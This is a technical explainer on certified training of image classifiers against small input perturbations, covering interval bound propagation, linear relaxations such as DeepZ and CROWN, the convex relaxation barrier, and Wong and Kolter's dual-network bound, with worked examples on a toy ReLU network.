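# Certified training with convex relaxations, and why tighter bounds often train worse networks

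## What certified training minimises

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can later prove their predictions stable under small changes to the input. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy in which every pixel has shifted by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. For each training image, certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss over all the small changes an attacker could make. Methods for computing this bound differ in how closely it follows the true worst case. Looser bounds have often produced better networks, a finding known as the paradox of certified training.

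### The worst-case loss

A classifier $f_\theta$ with weights θ takes an input x, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, and returns one score per class. These scores are its logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. To say what counts as a small change, one fixes a radius ε and lets every input coordinate move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. The allowed inputs form a box around x:

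$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The distance in this definition is the ℓ∞ norm. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel shift by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. This radius is common for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, use radii up to 0.3 or 0.4. The box models the attacker's power, not what people see as similar. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the box is valuable because it makes that power explicit and reproducible.

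Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace the training problem to Madry and colleagues, who posed it in 2018 as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

Here y is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (nearly always cross-entropy) and the expectation is over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, which must be computed for every image at every training step. Computing it exactly would take too long, because deciding whether some point of the box changes the prediction is NP-complete even for simple networks, and the known exact algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the network. Training methods therefore approximate it from below or from above.

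Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An attack searches the box for an input $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a high loss, and the optimiser then reduces the loss at that input. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every coordinate by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss and clips the result back into the box. The loss at $x_{\text{adv}}$ cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be low while the loss elsewhere in the box is high. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of an eight and a radius of 0.1. After 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points, the network still classified the worst input found as an eight. Exhaustive search found another input in the same box that the network classified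 as a two.

Certified training approximates from above, and the construction runs through the logit margin, the amount by which the correct class leads a wrong class j:

$$m_j(x') = f_\theta(x')_y - f_\theta(x')_j.$$

The network classifies x′ correctly exactly when all these margins are positive. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the margins,

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x')}\Big),$$

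and it rises whenever a margin falls. Suppose now that some procedure supplies numbers $\underline{m}_j$ that lie below $m_j(x')$ for every x′ in the box. Putting $\underline{m}_j$ in place of $m_j$ gives a value that is at least as large as the loss at every point of the box, the worst one included. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states the two properties of the loss on which this step relies: it must not change when all logits shift by the same constant, and it must increase with each wrong logit. If every $\underline{m}_j$ is positive, the procedure has certified the input, and no attack within the radius can change the prediction, whether or not anyone has invented it yet.

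Some procedures compute a separate lower bound $\underline{z}_j$ and upper bound $\overline{z}_j$ for each logit. They then form a worst-case logit vector $\hat{z}$ from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others, and compute the cross-entropy on $\hat{z}$. Usually no single input in the box produces this vector, because the input that most lowers the correct logit may not be the one that most raises each wrong logit. The loss is still a valid upper bound, but it is higher than necessary.

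The worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the certified loss, and De Palma notes that the more successful recent methods train on a combination of both. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the two.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to obtain the bounds is interval bound propagation, or IBP, in which each neuron carries nothing but a lower and an upper number. At the input these are x − ε and x + ε. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, transforms the midpoints μ and half-widths r of the intervals as follows:

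$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r, \qquad l' = \mu' - r', \qquad u' = \mu' + r'.$$

The bars stand for the absolute value of each entry. A negative weight turns an interval round, so that the upper end of the input produces the lower end of the output, but it widens the result just as a positive weight does. After the affine layer comes an activation function, in this literature mostly the ReLU, which returns max(0, v) for an input v. It never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of the interval:

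$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u).$$

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per training epoch with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) illustrates another relaxation with a toy network that also shows what information intervals lose. Two inputs a and b each range over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes a + b and a − b, a ReLU follows on each, and the last layer outputs the sum and the difference of the two ReLUs. IBP gives a + b and a − b the interval [−2, 2], each ReLU the interval [0, 2], the sum [0, 4] and the difference [−2, 2]. The true range of the sum is [0, 2]. One ReLU reaches 2 only when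 a and b are both 1, and the other only when a is 1 and b is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. IBP misses this because it bounds each ReLU separately.

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, meaning that the interval of inputs reaching each one includes negative and positive values. If the interval lies entirely at or above zero, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and if it lies entirely at or below zero, the ReLU outputs zero. In either case the neuron is stable and is linear over the whole box. The graph of an unstable ReLU bends at zero, inside the interval, so it is not a convex set. A fast method has to replace it with a convex set that contains it, called a convex relaxation. IBP uses a rectangle. Tighter relaxations enclose the graph between slanted straight lines and trace how those lines depend on the input back through the layers.

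Merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of the logits removes part of the slack in IBP without extra computation. If the toy network's two outputs are logits and the sum is the correct class, bounding the logits separately gives a worst-case vector of (0, 2), a margin of −2 and a loss of about 2.13. But the sum minus the difference is twice the second ReLU's output, and the interval for that quantity is [0, 4]. The merged calculation therefore raises the lower bound on the margin from −2 to 0, which is the exact minimum here, and reduces the loss to 0.69. If the first logit had an extra bias of 1, the merged calculation would certify the input and the separate one would not. Gowal and colleagues call this step elision of the last layer and report a small but consistent gain from it.

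### Raising the radius gradually

Because the formula for r′ uses absolute values, the half-widths only ever add up and never cancel. In a network that nobody has trained for the purpose, the intervals at the output can therefore be far wider than the true ranges, and training that starts at the full radius is unstable. Gowal and colleagues solved the problem with a schedule. They begin with ε = 0, where the worst-case logits coincide with the ordinary ones and the certified loss is the standard loss, and raise ε slowly to its target. Their ablation experiments found this schedule necessary. At the same time they shift weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one,

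$$L = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{z}, y),$$

where κ starts at 1 and in their experiments ends at 1/2. The target radius may also exceed the one at which they later test the network: their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3 had trained at 0.4.

Later papers call the period in which ε grows the ramp-up. Any epochs (passes over the training data) of purely standard training before it are the warm-up. These phases can take up much of a run. Jovanović and colleagues train their MNIST networks for 200 epochs, with up to 10 of warm-up and then 50 or 100 of ramp-up. For IBP on CIFAR-10 they use 3,200 epochs, with 320 of warm-up and 1,600 of ramp-up. Better initialisation and regularisation have since shortened the schedules but not removed them. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over the settings of older and newer methods. They found that plain IBP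 did better with longer warm-up and ramp-up phases than earlier papers had used, and with more weight on the ordinary loss. Many of those earlier papers had dropped the κ schedule as unnecessary.

### Certifying the finished network

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a program proves that it does so throughout the box. Verified error is 100% minus this share. Both depend on the program used. Reusing the relaxation from training is quick but can fail to certify a robust input. A complete verifier gives an exact answer if it has enough time. It typically uses branch and bound, which splits an unstable ReLU into its two linear cases, bounds each case separately, and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU, so researchers set a time limit. Gowal and colleagues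 allowed a solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Kaulen and colleagues set the limit at 1,000 seconds and found that on CIFAR-10 a limit of 100 seconds would have left their comparison of methods unchanged. Because an image without a proof counts as a failure, published certified accuracies can understate a network's robustness but not overstate it.

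How much a complete verifier lowers the verified error depends on the radius. For networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP, the verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 8.21% with IBP alone and 8.05% with the complete verifier. On CIFAR-10, the complete verifier lowered it from 68.44% to 67.96% at 8/255, but from 55.88% to 49.98% at 2/255. That drop of almost six points comes from the verifier and not from the training, and it can easily be larger than the difference between two training methods.

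The choice of relaxation also matters when verifying a trained network. Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional network with IBP and, using IBP again, certified 86.8% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. On the same network, DeepZ and CROWN, which are normally much tighter, each certified fewer than half. IBP certified 0.4% for a network trained with DeepZ. Because training fits a network to the particular bound in its loss, Jovanović and colleagues usually certify each network with the relaxation used to train it.

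### Why robust networks need certified training

A network trained only against attacks can resist them and still be hard to certify afterwards. Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network this way, with 100 PGD steps per image and a ramp-up to ε = 0.3. It reached 98.2% accuracy on clean digits and 91.0% under PGD attack, but the best of the five relaxations they tried, CROWN, gave a certified accuracy of only 11.9%. Certified training of the same architecture raised that figure to between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the relaxation. The other two measures were moderately lower, with clean accuracy between 92.5% and 95.9% and accuracy under attack between 84.3% and 89.7%.

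None of the five relaxations is a complete verifier, so the adversarially trained network's true robustness lies somewhere between 11.9% and 91.0%. Complete verifiers also have trouble with such networks. Gowal and colleagues could not verify their own adversarially trained networks beyond trivial bounds within the time limit, and De Palma reports in 2026 that verifiers still fail to certify such networks in reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. These networks may well be robust, but without certification they offer no guarantee.

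If training minimises an upper bound, the tightness of that bound ought to matter. Any excess over the true worst-case loss penalises the network for outputs that no input in the box can produce, and changing the weights to reduce this excess may not help against a real attack. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) give the usual argument in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. A more precise relaxation overestimates less, so it constrains the network less, which should allow higher accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations certify more test images than IBP does on a network with standard training, and it is natural to assume that this advantage carries over to training with the same relaxations.

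## How linear relaxations bound a network's output

Linear relaxations keep part of the dependency between neurons that IBP discards. They bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, then combine these functions to bound the output in terms of the input alone. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) places the fast verifiers of the time in a single framework. The verifiers that use linear bounds differ mainly in which lines they use to bound an unstable ReLU.

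### Backsubstitution

Write $h^{(i)}$ for the vector of outputs of layer i, with $h^{(0)} = x'$ for the perturbed input. Every neuron j of layer i gets one lower and one upper linear function of the previous layer:

$$\underline{a}^\top h^{(i-1)} + \underline{d} \;\le\; h^{(i)}_j \;\le\; \overline{a}^\top h^{(i-1)} + \overline{d}.$$

The relaxation is exact for affine layers and stable ReLUs, because both bounds equal the function itself. Only an unstable ReLU needs different lines for its lower and upper bounds.

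Backsubstitution turns these local bounds into bounds on the whole network. To bound a neuron from above, one starts with its upper linear function, in which every neuron of the previous layer has a coefficient. A neuron with a positive coefficient gives way to its own upper bound. A neuron with a negative coefficient gives way to its lower bound, because the expression is then largest when that neuron is smallest. Repeating the step layer by layer leaves an expression in the input coordinates only, $p^\top x' + q$. Its maximum over the box has a closed form:

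$$h^{(i)}_j \;\le\; p^\top x + \varepsilon \sum_k |p_k| + q.$$

The lower bound is computed the same way with the signs reversed. Absolute values appear only in this last step, after contributions of opposite sign have cancelled, whereas in IBP they appear at every layer.

The lines that bound an unstable ReLU depend on the interval [l, u] of its input, so a program must bound one layer before it can compute the lines for the next. It runs a separate backsubstitution for each layer that feeds a ReLU, and a final one for the logit margins.

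### The lines around an unstable ReLU

Let v be the input of an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u. The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on this interval joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u - l},$$

and its equation is λ(v − l). DeepZ and CROWN both use it as their upper line and differ in the lower one. The table gives the lines for each relaxation and the area they enclose, which measures how much the relaxation adds to the graph of the ReLU.

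| Relaxation | Lower line | Upper line | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP and hBox | 0 | u | u(u − l) |
| DeepZ | λv | λ(v − l) | −ul |
| CROWN | 0 if −l ≥ u, otherwise v | λ(v − l) | ½ min(u, −l)(u − l) |

DeepZ bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines, so its region is a parallelogram. hBox uses the same rectangle as IBP for an unstable ReLU. Unlike IBP, it treats affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly and applies backsubstitution.

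CROWN comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They start from the fact that any line αv with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. The area between such a line and the ReLU is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\alpha\, l^2 + (1-\alpha)\, u^2\big).$$

This area is linear in α, so it is smallest at slope 0 when the negative part of the interval is longer and at slope 1 when the positive part is longer. CROWN chooses the slope for each neuron by this rule. The switch between 0 and 1 makes its bounds jump as the weights change, which matters for training. The resulting region is never larger in area than DeepZ's, and equals it only when −l = u. Zhang and colleagues apply the same scheme to tanh, sigmoid and arctan, using tangent lines and chords in place of the ReLU's lines.

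Several research groups derived the same bounds from different starting points, so some relaxations have several names. Jovanović and colleagues list the equivalences. DeepZ gives the same bounds as CAP (the bound that Wong and Kolter derived from a dual problem), Fast-Lin and Neurify. IBP is also called Box, and hBox is also called symbolic intervals. CROWN is mathematically identical to DeepPoly. Implementations of equivalent methods can differ in speed, but they return the same bounds for a given network and input box. The DeepZ and CROWN relaxations are also closely related. As Salman and colleagues point out, Wong and Kolter's algorithm works with any lower slope α between 0 and 1. Setting α = λ gives Fast-Lin, and choosing 0 or 1 by CROWN's rule gives CROWN.

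### A network worked by hand

The toy network from the previous section shows how these choices play out. The inputs a and b each range over [−1, 1], the hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a-b),$$

and the output is their sum. Its true range is [0, 2], and IBP gives [0, 4].

Both ReLUs have the input interval [−2, 2], so λ = ½ and the upper line lies 1 above the lower one. DeepZ therefore bounds the hidden neurons by

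$$\tfrac12(a+b) \le h_1 \le \tfrac12(a+b) + 1, \qquad \tfrac12(a-b) \le h_2 \le \tfrac12(a-b) + 1.$$

Adding the two lines, the terms in b cancel:

$$a \;\le\; h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; a + 2.$$

Since a lies between −1 and 1, the result is [−1, 3]. For the difference h₁ − h₂, the sign of each coefficient determines which line backsubstitution uses, so the upper bound takes the upper line of h₁ and the lower line of h₂. This gives b + 1, which is at most 2, the exact maximum of h₁ − h₂.

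CROWN uses the same upper lines, so its upper bound on the sum is also 3. Its rule for choosing the slope of the lower lines ties here, because the two ends of the interval [−2, 2] are equally far from zero. Jovanović and colleagues set the slope to 0 in a tie, which gives a lower bound of 0 and a result of [0, 3]. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1, which gives a lower bound of (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a. Its minimum is −2, so the result is [−2, 3]. Both results are valid, and the area between the lines at each ReLU is the same, but the first lower bound is exact and the second is looser than DeepZ's. The area at a single ReLU is therefore only a rule of thumb for how tight the output bounds will be.

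α-CROWN replaces the rule of thumb with an optimisation. It treats the lower slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the lower bound on the output. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the optimisation may stop at any time without losing the guarantee. In the toy network, slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two neurons give

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\ge\; (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,a + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,b,$$

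whose minimum over the box is −2 max(α₁, α₂). Starting from slopes of 1, the optimisation lowers them to 0 and improves the bound from −2 to 0. It cannot improve the upper bound of 3, because both neurons enter the sum with a positive coefficient and the upper bound uses only their upper lines.

DeepZ gives a tighter upper bound on h₁ + h₂ than IBP (3 instead of 4) but a looser lower bound (−1 instead of 0). IBP keeps the lower bound of each ReLU output at or above 0, while DeepZ's lower line is negative wherever v is negative, so its parallelogram contains outputs that no ReLU can produce. Which relaxation certifies more depends on how the network uses the sum. If the logit margin were h₁ + h₂ + ½, IBP would certify the input with a lower bound of ½, and DeepZ would fail with −½. If the margin were 3½ − h₁ − h₂, the two bounds would be swapped and only DeepZ would certify the input. A verifier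 that runs both can keep the better bound on each side, which here gives [0, 3].

hBox gives [0, 4] on this network, the same as IBP, because both ReLUs are unstable. The two relaxations part once a ReLU is stable. Adding 2 to the input of each hidden neuron moves both intervals to [0, 4], where the ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. hBox then computes the sum as 2a + 4 and finds the exact range [2, 6]. IBP adds the two intervals and gets [0, 8]. Jovanović and colleagues outline why hBox is never looser than IBP. The two use identical bounds for unstable and inactive ReLUs, and for an active one hBox keeps the equation h = v where IBP keeps only the interval. Among the relaxations that Balauca and colleagues compare (IBP, hBox, CROWN and the CROWN-IBP bound), this is the only pair with a strict order.

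IBP can give tighter bounds than DeepZ or CROWN. On the IBP-trained convolutional network described earlier, it certified far more images than either of them. In such a network, IBP's rectangles fit well, while the slanted lines of DeepZ and CROWN admit negative outputs that the rectangles exclude.

### Cost and the CROWN-IBP bound

IBP passes two numbers per neuron forward through the network once, while backsubstitution passes a matrix backward. The matrix has one row for each neuron being bounded and one column for each neuron in the layer it has reached, and each step multiplies it by another weight matrix. With n neurons per layer, a step takes on the order of n³ operations, and bounding layer k takes k steps. CROWN must do this for every layer in turn, so Zhang and colleagues calculate that a network with m layers takes O(m²n³) operations, which means that doubling the depth roughly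 quadruples the time.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the better lines improve precision. For each of 100 images, they searched for the largest radius that a method could certify against one randomly chosen wrong class. The lines depend on the intervals, so the search has to recompute every interval at every radius. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius was 0.0082 with Fast-Lin and 0.0100 with CROWN, an improvement of 21%. The computation took an average of 1.5 seconds with Fast-Lin and 3.6 seconds with CROWN. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's radius was 26% larger, and the time rose from 9.0 to 16.7 seconds. The same paper reports a time of about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. These times are acceptable for checking a finished network, but far less time is available per image during training.

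Memory is also a limit. When Jovanović and colleagues trained a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with CROWN, they ran out of graphics card memory even though the network had only four layers. According to Balauca and colleagues, DeepZ's description of a layer grows linearly with depth, while hBox's stays the same size. hBox therefore avoids much of the growth in memory, but its rectangles at the unstable ReLUs are looser.

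Most of CROWN's computation goes to the hidden layers, since each needs its own backsubstitution to compute l and u. The CROWN-IBP bound takes these intervals from IBP and runs a single CROWN backsubstitution, from the logit margins to the input. The matrix then has only one row per wrong class, and computation grows linearly with depth. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced this combination. The training method, also called CROWN-IBP, moves from this bound to plain IBP during training.

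On the toy network the CROWN-IBP bound equals CROWN's, because IBP is exact for the first affine layer and supplies the correct interval [−2, 2] for both neurons. The difference appears with a second hidden layer. Suppose the network continues with

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 3).$$

The true output is always 0 because the sum never exceeds 2. CROWN bounds the sum by 3, so the new ReLU has no positive inputs and is stable, and CROWN's output bound is exactly 0. IBP bounds the sum by 4, which gives the new ReLU the input interval [−3, 1] and an upper bound of 1. CROWN-IBP uses the same interval, so it must relax the ReLU with an upper line of slope ¼, which equals (h₁ + h₂)/4. Backsubstitution turns this into (a + 2)/4, which has a maximum of ¾. CROWN-IBP's last step is the same as CROWN's, but its output bound is looser because it starts from a wider hidden interval.

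CROWN can also give looser bounds than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues trained a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST with IBP for a radius of 0.3. IBP certified 74.0% of the test images, the CROWN-IBP bound 64.5% and CROWN 3.7%. CROWN and the CROWN-IBP bound differ only in where the hidden intervals come from, so CROWN's own intervals must have been much looser than IBP's on that network. Balauca and colleagues say the CROWN-IBP bound is empirically between IBP and CROWN in precision, but that this isn't guaranteed.

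### The single-neuron barrier

DeepZ and CROWN both add something to the tightest convex set around one ReLU, which is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

$$\max(0, v) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \lambda (v - l).$$

The triangle has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. It has two lower bounds, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ v. Backsubstitution can use only one of them, but a linear program (LP) can use both. The LP's variables are the values of all the neurons, and its constraints are the affine layers and one triangle per unstable ReLU. Minimizing the logit margin under these constraints gives a lower bound on the network's true margin.

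Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU on its own, over the interval of its input, can give a tighter bound than this minimum. Some of these methods solve a dual problem, in which adjustable weights replace the constraints and every choice of weights yields a valid bound. The theorem also shows that, for ReLU networks, taking the dual of the original non-convex problem without relaxing it first gives no tighter bound, because the best bound from that dual equals the one from the triangles.

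The ceiling also applies to α-CROWN, as long as it uses the same hidden intervals as the LP. Jovanović and colleagues describe an apparent exception, β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN to the case splits of branch and bound. In practice, it can give tighter bounds than the triangle LP when it also optimises the slopes used to compute the hidden intervals, while the LP uses fixed intervals.

To find out whether the ceiling matters, Salman and colleagues computed it. They solved two LPs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its interval, and then the LPs for the margins. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table shows four of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It compares the verified error from the triangle LP with those from Wong and Kolter's bound, which equals DeepZ's, and an exact solver. The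 solver had an hour per problem. Where it ran out of time, the table gives a range that must contain the true error.

| Training | Radius | Exact solver | Triangle LP | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

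On the network trained against PGD attacks, the best possible triangles improve on DeepZ by about 10 points but still miss the exact solver's upper limit by 27 points. So at least 27% of the test images are robust but cannot be certified by any method under the ceiling. A second experiment, on ten images per dataset, measured radii instead of error rates. For MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an attack was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius that the relaxations could certify.

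The last two rows show networks trained on a relaxed bound, and for these the triangle LP comes within three points of the true value. The looseness depends on the network as much as on the relaxation, and training can remove most of it. Salman and colleagues wrote that the barrier need not be a problem for training, and gave IBP as an example of a loose bound that trains well. But they also expected that "in all cases, tighter estimates should lead to better results", which the paradox contradicts.

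### Relaxations that pass the barrier

Salman and colleagues trace the remaining looseness to three causes. First, the relaxation bounds each neuron's input with a separate interval, which ignores how the inputs of different neurons in a layer depend on each other. Second, errors in the intervals of early layers widen those of later layers. Third, every unstable ReLU loosens the bound slightly, and branch and bound can remove this looseness.

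The toy network shows the first cause. The triangle LP still gives [0, 3] for the sum, because its constraints allow a = 1, b = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 3/2. In the real network both neurons would output 1 at that input. The triangles have to cover every pair of ReLU inputs in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. But the pairs (a + b, a − b) that actually occur satisfy

$$|a+b| + |a-b| = 2\max(|a|, |b|) \le 2$$

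and so fill only a diamond inside the square. On the diamond, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2. A multi-neuron relaxation derives constraints of this kind for groups of ReLUs and adds them to the LP, which here makes the upper bound exact. The price is the work of finding such constraints for many groups, and Jovanović and colleagues count these methods among the prohibitively costly ones.

It is also possible to pass the barrier one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives a stronger relaxation by treating a ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it. The triangle depends on the inputs a and b only through their sum. Using the two inputs separately gives

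$$h_1 \le 1 + b, \qquad h_2 \le 1 - b.$$

Both inequalities hold because each ReLU outputs either 0 or a ± b, and neither value can exceed 1 ± b when a and b lie between −1 and 1. Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, the true maximum, without any constraint that involves both neurons. The barrier therefore applies only to relaxations that start from the input interval of each ReLU. In that paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm based on the stronger inequalities certified more than the best method under the barrier could.

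Semidefinite relaxations capture dependencies between neurons through products of their values. They begin with an exact description of the ReLU by the conditions

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge v, \qquad h\,(h - v) = 0,$$

of which the last forces h to be either 0 or v. All products of inputs and neurons go into one large matrix. For a real network state this matrix has rank one, which is a non-convex condition. The relaxation drops it and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative. The bounds can be much tighter than those of an LP, but the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons.

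Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, propose an intermediate relaxation that keeps the triangles and adds only selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer in the standard setting. Linear inequalities bound each product, and a condition on a 2 × 2 matrix relates it to the squares of its two factors. Conditions of this size are second-order cone constraints, which solvers handle with far less computation than one large semidefinite matrix. If all methods start from the same intervals, the new bound is never looser than the LP's and never tighter than that of a semidefinite relaxation that includes the same linear constraints.

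Their clearest comparison uses an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at a radius of 0.1. The LP relaxation certified 12.31% of the images, the second-order cone relaxation 52.31% and the semidefinite relaxation 86.15%. PGD attacks left 90.00% correctly classified, so the semidefinite result is close to the network's true robust accuracy. The semidefinite relaxation took 329 minutes per image, compared with 0.31 minutes for the second-order cone relaxation. A cascade that tries the faster relaxations first for each wrong class also certified 86.15%, in 45 minutes per image, which is still far too slow for a training loop. The network had trained with a semidefinite regulariser, which probably favours the semidefinite verifier, because networks adapt closely to the bound they train on.

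Extra precision adds little certified accuracy on networks trained with IBP or linear relaxations. Maleki and colleagues compared their second-order cone relaxation with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines optimised slopes with branch and bound, on samples of 300 MNIST and 200 CIFAR-10 images. They gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds per property. Wherever both verifiers finished, their certified accuracies differed by at most 2.67 percentage points, or eight images, and the cone relaxation usually certified more. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP and tested at 2/255, both certified 39.5% of the images, which was also the accuracy under a PGD attack. Certified accuracy falls below accuracy under PGD when the test radius exceeds the training radius. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two MNIST networks trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.15. The cone relaxation finished but certified only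 8.00% and 7.33% of the images, while 32.00% and 34.33% withstood PGD.

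## Training through dual networks, zonotopes and automatic linear bounds

Training on a linear relaxation requires a lower bound on every logit margin of every image in a batch, and the gradient of that bound with respect to the weights. A standard LP solver can compute the bounds but is too slow for a training loop. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups developed faster methods. The error rates below date from those years, and newer methods have improved on them.

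### The dual network

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) define the adversarial polytope as the set of all logit vectors that a network can produce from inputs in the box. This set is not convex, so they enclose it in a larger convex set by replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle. If the correct class has the largest logit at every point of the larger set, it also does for every input in the box. Minimising the margin between the correct class and one wrong class over the larger set is the triangle LP of the previous section.

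Every LP has a dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint. Adding up the constraints with these weights produces a new inequality that all feasible points of the LP satisfy. If the multipliers meet the conditions of the dual problem, this inequality gives a lower bound J on the margin. The best multipliers make J equal to the minimum of the LP, and any others that meet the conditions give a valid but possibly looser bound. Training can therefore skip the optimisation if it can quickly construct one feasible set of multipliers.

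Wong and Kolter found that the dual conditions have the form of a second network, which runs from the logits back to the input. Let $W_i$ and $b_i$ be the weights and biases that lead from layer i to layer i + 1, with the input as layer 1. The vector c picks the margin out of the logits, with +1 for the correct class and −1 for the wrong one. The dual network starts from −c. To cross an affine layer, it multiplies by the transposed weights:

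$$\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}.$$

To cross a layer of ReLUs, it multiplies each entry of $\hat\nu_i$ by a factor to get $\nu_i$. The factor is 0 for an inactive ReLU and 1 for an active one. At an unstable ReLU, a positive entry gets the factor λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. A negative entry gets a factor α, which may be any number between 0 and 1 and is the slope of the lower line. Ordinary backpropagation works the same way except at the unstable ReLUs. The bound is then

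$$J = -\sum_i \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \varepsilon \|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{\text{unstable } (i,j)} l_{ij} \max(0, \nu_{ij}).$$

The first two terms come from the biases and the unperturbed image. The third is the most that a perturbation can subtract, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The last term comes from the relaxation, and it is never positive because $l_{ij}$ is negative.

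On the toy network, DeepZ certified the margin 3½ − h₁ − h₂ with a lower bound of ½, and the dual network gives the same bound. It starts from −1, which the last layer turns into (1, 1). Both ReLUs are unstable with λ = ½, so they scale this to (½, ½), and the first layer turns it into (1, 0). The bias contributes 3½, the perturbation subtracts 1, and each unstable ReLU subtracts 2 × ½ = 1, so J = ½. For the margin h₁ + h₂ + ½, the entries that reach the ReLUs are negative, so the bound depends on α. Using the same α for both ReLUs gives J = ½ − 2α, which is −½ for α = ½ and ½ for α = 0. Both are correct lower bounds, since the margin's true minimum is ½, but only α = 0 gives a positive bound and certifies the input.

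Wong and Kolter set α = λ throughout. Positive and negative entries are then multiplied by the same factor, so the whole backward pass is linear and J equals the DeepZ bound. The same formula gives the intervals [l, u] of the hidden neurons when each hidden layer in turn is treated as the output. Because the pass is linear, the algorithm can extend its matrices from one layer to the next without starting again. It still has to send one vector through the network for every input coordinate (784 for an MNIST digit) and another for every unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter identify this as the least scalable part of their method.

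The loss is the cross-entropy with the margins replaced by the values of J for all the wrong classes. Every step is differentiable, including the computation of the hidden intervals, so training also pushes the weights toward values that make these intervals narrower. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs took about five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Some runs at ε = 0.1 got stuck, depending on the random initial weights. All of them converged when the radius ε started at 0.05 and increased in steps over the first half of the epochs.

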